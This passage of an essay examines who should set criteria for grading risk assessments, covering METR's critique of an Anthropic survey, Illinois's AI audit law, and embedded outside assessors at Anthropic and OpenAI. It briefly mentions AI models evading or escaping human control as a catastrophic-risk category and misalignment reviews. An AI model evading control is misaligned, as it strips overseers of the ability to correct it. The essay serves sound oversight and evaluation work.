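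But practitioners may also turn their habits into criteria. The human reliability experts had a reason for objecting when Claude split up two tasks that analysts usually combine, but not every convention has a reason behind it. Practitioners disagree with each other too, and others in the field would have given marks for the list of assets and attackers that Shostack criticised.

Interviews can't separate habits from methods that work, because people will describe both as good practice. An analyst trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses might recommend a criterion that rewards using that method, though the published trials have not found that it makes analysts more accurate. To find out whether a criterion identifies better work, someone has to compare documents that meet it with documents that don't, using an independent measure such as planted errors or later events.

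A more modest defence of practitioners' criteria is that they catch careless work. Bishop reports that supporters of the tradecraft standards and many of their critics think the standards improved on what came before, and describes them as necessary but insufficient for good analysis. That description seems roughly right for most rubrics derived from practitioners.

Van Gelder argues that designing a good rubric takes expertise in evaluation as well as knowledge of the subject. A rubric written without that expertise is likely to have serious problems. Even a rubric written with it would have some, because any method for grading complicated work involves compromises.

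A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, shows what measurement specialists can notice and the limits of what they know. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating scientific research, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the survey.

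The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 1% or 45% would have given the same answer, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%.

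The wording also leaned towards reassurance, since this question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five employees initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but pointed out that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five never answered the question directly. According to METR (2026), this amounted to counting a missing response as a negative one.

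A biologist might have missed most of this. But Anthropic's argument also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous research, such as work on biological weapons, and a biologist would have been much more useful for assessing that assumption. METR thought the assumption was likely to be true, but did not investigate it deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

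### Decision-makers and the people at risk

The health ministry has a strong claim to judge whether an assessment answers its question. According to a piece in The Cipher Brief, Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, treated usefulness to the decision-maker as a key test of quality. Directive 203 lists relevance fifth among its nine standards, on the sixth of eight pages, and the piece's author worries that analysts may conclude relevance isn't a priority.

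Usefulness can conflict with accuracy, though, and the piece acknowledges that demands for speed and relevance will be in tension with rigour. A minister who has to decide by Friday may well prefer "very unlikely, high confidence, no action needed" to two pages explaining that the records are inconclusive. If the minister's satisfaction is a criterion, analysts have a reason to sound more certain than they are. Decision-makers may also favour a particular conclusion. Before the Iraq war, a better description of Curve Ball's reliability might have been relevant to officials but unwelcome.

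Graders could use readers' knowledge without rewarding reports for pleasing them by testing what readers understood. After an official reads the pump assessment, a grader could ask how likely an attack is according to the report, and compare the answer with the probability the analyst had in mind. Stastny and Lehner's readers disagreed widely, so some reports would probably fail this test even if every reader called them clear.

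People exposed to the risk can point out harms that experts leave out or underrate. A parent might care whether an alarm will wake a child who sleeps heavily, while a wearer who lives alone might care more about whether anyone else gets the warning. Yet none of the grading studies described so far appears to have asked people at risk to help write the criteria.

Their incentives are different too. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that outside scientists could be harmed if people lost control of AI, but stand to gain much less from faster development than AI companies' employees. Cotra expects that involving these scientists would lead to a different balance between safety and speed. The same argument applies at least as well to members of the public.

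People exposed to a risk aren't necessarily good at estimating it, and they may disagree about how much of it is acceptable. Somebody also has to choose who speaks for them, which is difficult when a product affects nearly everyone. These are reasons to limit their role in deciding which hazards are real, but much weaker reasons to exclude them from deciding which harms count.

### Illinois's audits

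Regulators and legislators have the authority to choose criteria for the public, but they tend to favour requirements that an auditor can check. For example, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law on July 6, 2026 that covers AI developers' own risk documents. From January 1, 2028, it requires AI companies to hire an independent auditor every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train sufficiently large models.

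The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* divides the choice of criteria between three parties.

The legislature decided which harms count. A risk is "catastrophic" if a model could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An incident that injured 40 people would not qualify, nor would one that cost as much as Knight Capital's software failure. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. These are value judgements, and it is reasonable for elected politicians to make them.

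The developer, not the law, sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer has to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses those thresholds.

The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with this part of the law, which includes following the developer's own framework. If the law covered insulin pumps, the manufacturer might write in its framework that the alarm must sound at 20% charge, and the auditor would check that it does. The pump could pass even if wearers need a warning at 40%.

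Legislators had a sensible reason to leave the thresholds to developers, since a technical limit written into law in 2026 might be obsolete before the first audit. Publishing the thresholds also lets outsiders criticise them. But because developers set the thresholds themselves, compliance with the law is weak evidence that the risk is low.

An auditor could arguably also examine whether a risk assessment is misleading, because the same part of the law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It is unclear how far the auditor could take this, because the ban does not cover statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

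Before the bill passed, its critics asked who would be qualified to make these judgments. CNHI reported that John Curran, the state Senate's Republican leader, saw nothing in the bill to stop a "next-door neighbor" from becoming an auditor. Legislators then amended it to require auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of these models. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to the Daily Herald.

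TechNet represents companies that the law could affect, but the objection has merit. The law tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, a profession that has had decades to work out what it means. Nothing comparable exists for AI safety. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. The law firm DLA Piper notes in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) that auditors must also assess a developer's "internal controls", which the law doesn't otherwise define. Until someone writes more detailed standards, the first auditors will have to supply many of the criteria themselves.

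Those auditors will work for the companies they judge. The law bans either side from having a financial interest in the other, and a developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer can hire a different auditor the following year, which gives a firm that wants repeat business some reason to be lenient. A draft federal bill would reduce the problem by having the government license and oversee auditing organisations, though developers would still hire them.

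The public will see only a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report. DLA Piper points out that the state has no explicit right to an unredacted copy either. Members of the public can report safety incidents to the state, but the law gives them no part in choosing what auditors look for.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers know their own models best, but they also have the most to lose from an unfavourable assessment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, calls Anthropic's risk reports a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside assessors much more access, over a year before Illinois's audit requirement takes effect.

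In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team of six from METR would have access similar to an employee's. METR publishes its own conclusions, which Anthropic can't veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Anthropic still has a lot of influence over the terms. It wants evaluators to have expertise in assessing advanced models and to be independent, which includes holding no equity in Anthropic. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages severe risks, describes what an external review should contain. Anthropic also picks the reviewers of its risk reports. It says that since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has had to approve those reviewers and has been able to request a review.

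According to METR's account of its funding, it takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use a significant amount of free access to their models. This is a much smaller conflict of interest than a fee would be, but METR's work would be harder if the companies withdrew that access.

METR graded the February risk report before it had this access, when Anthropic could still veto publication of the review, but it appears to have chosen its own criteria. It picked out the report's main claims and judged each on three dimensions: whether the reasoning supported the claim, whether Anthropic had explained the evidence adequately, and whether METR agreed with the claim, using evidence from any source. It gave these grades to three of the claims, on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the miscounted survey response:

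| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |

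Grading the conclusion separately from the reasoning is a strength because it let METR write both that the risk was very low and that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. A single total score would have obscured the difference between these two findings.

The severity levels are less satisfactory. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. By the time of the review, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR writes that without such outside evidence, it would probably have requested more information and might have rated some issues as critical. The grade for Anthropic's reasoning therefore depended partly on what happened after the report came out. Someone grading a risk report on the day a model is released, when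 the grade matters most, would not have that evidence.

In November, METR published a review of the same section of Anthropic's next risk report, this time with access to a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic chose the threshold, but an outsider with good access could question whether the models were still below it, which is better than letting the developer decide both.

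Another outside review had less access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Earlier terms let Anthropic veto publication, but it did not do so or redact anything.

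In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Agreeing the scope gives OpenAI some say over what the assessors examine, even if it has no say over what they conclude.

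Cotra wants assessors to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell which assessors are competent. This would also make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly assessor. But developers will not let assessors publish everything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

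That is a legitimate concern, since helping competitors move faster could increase the risk. It also means readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR says could often be interpreted in several ways. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers have some idea of what is missing.
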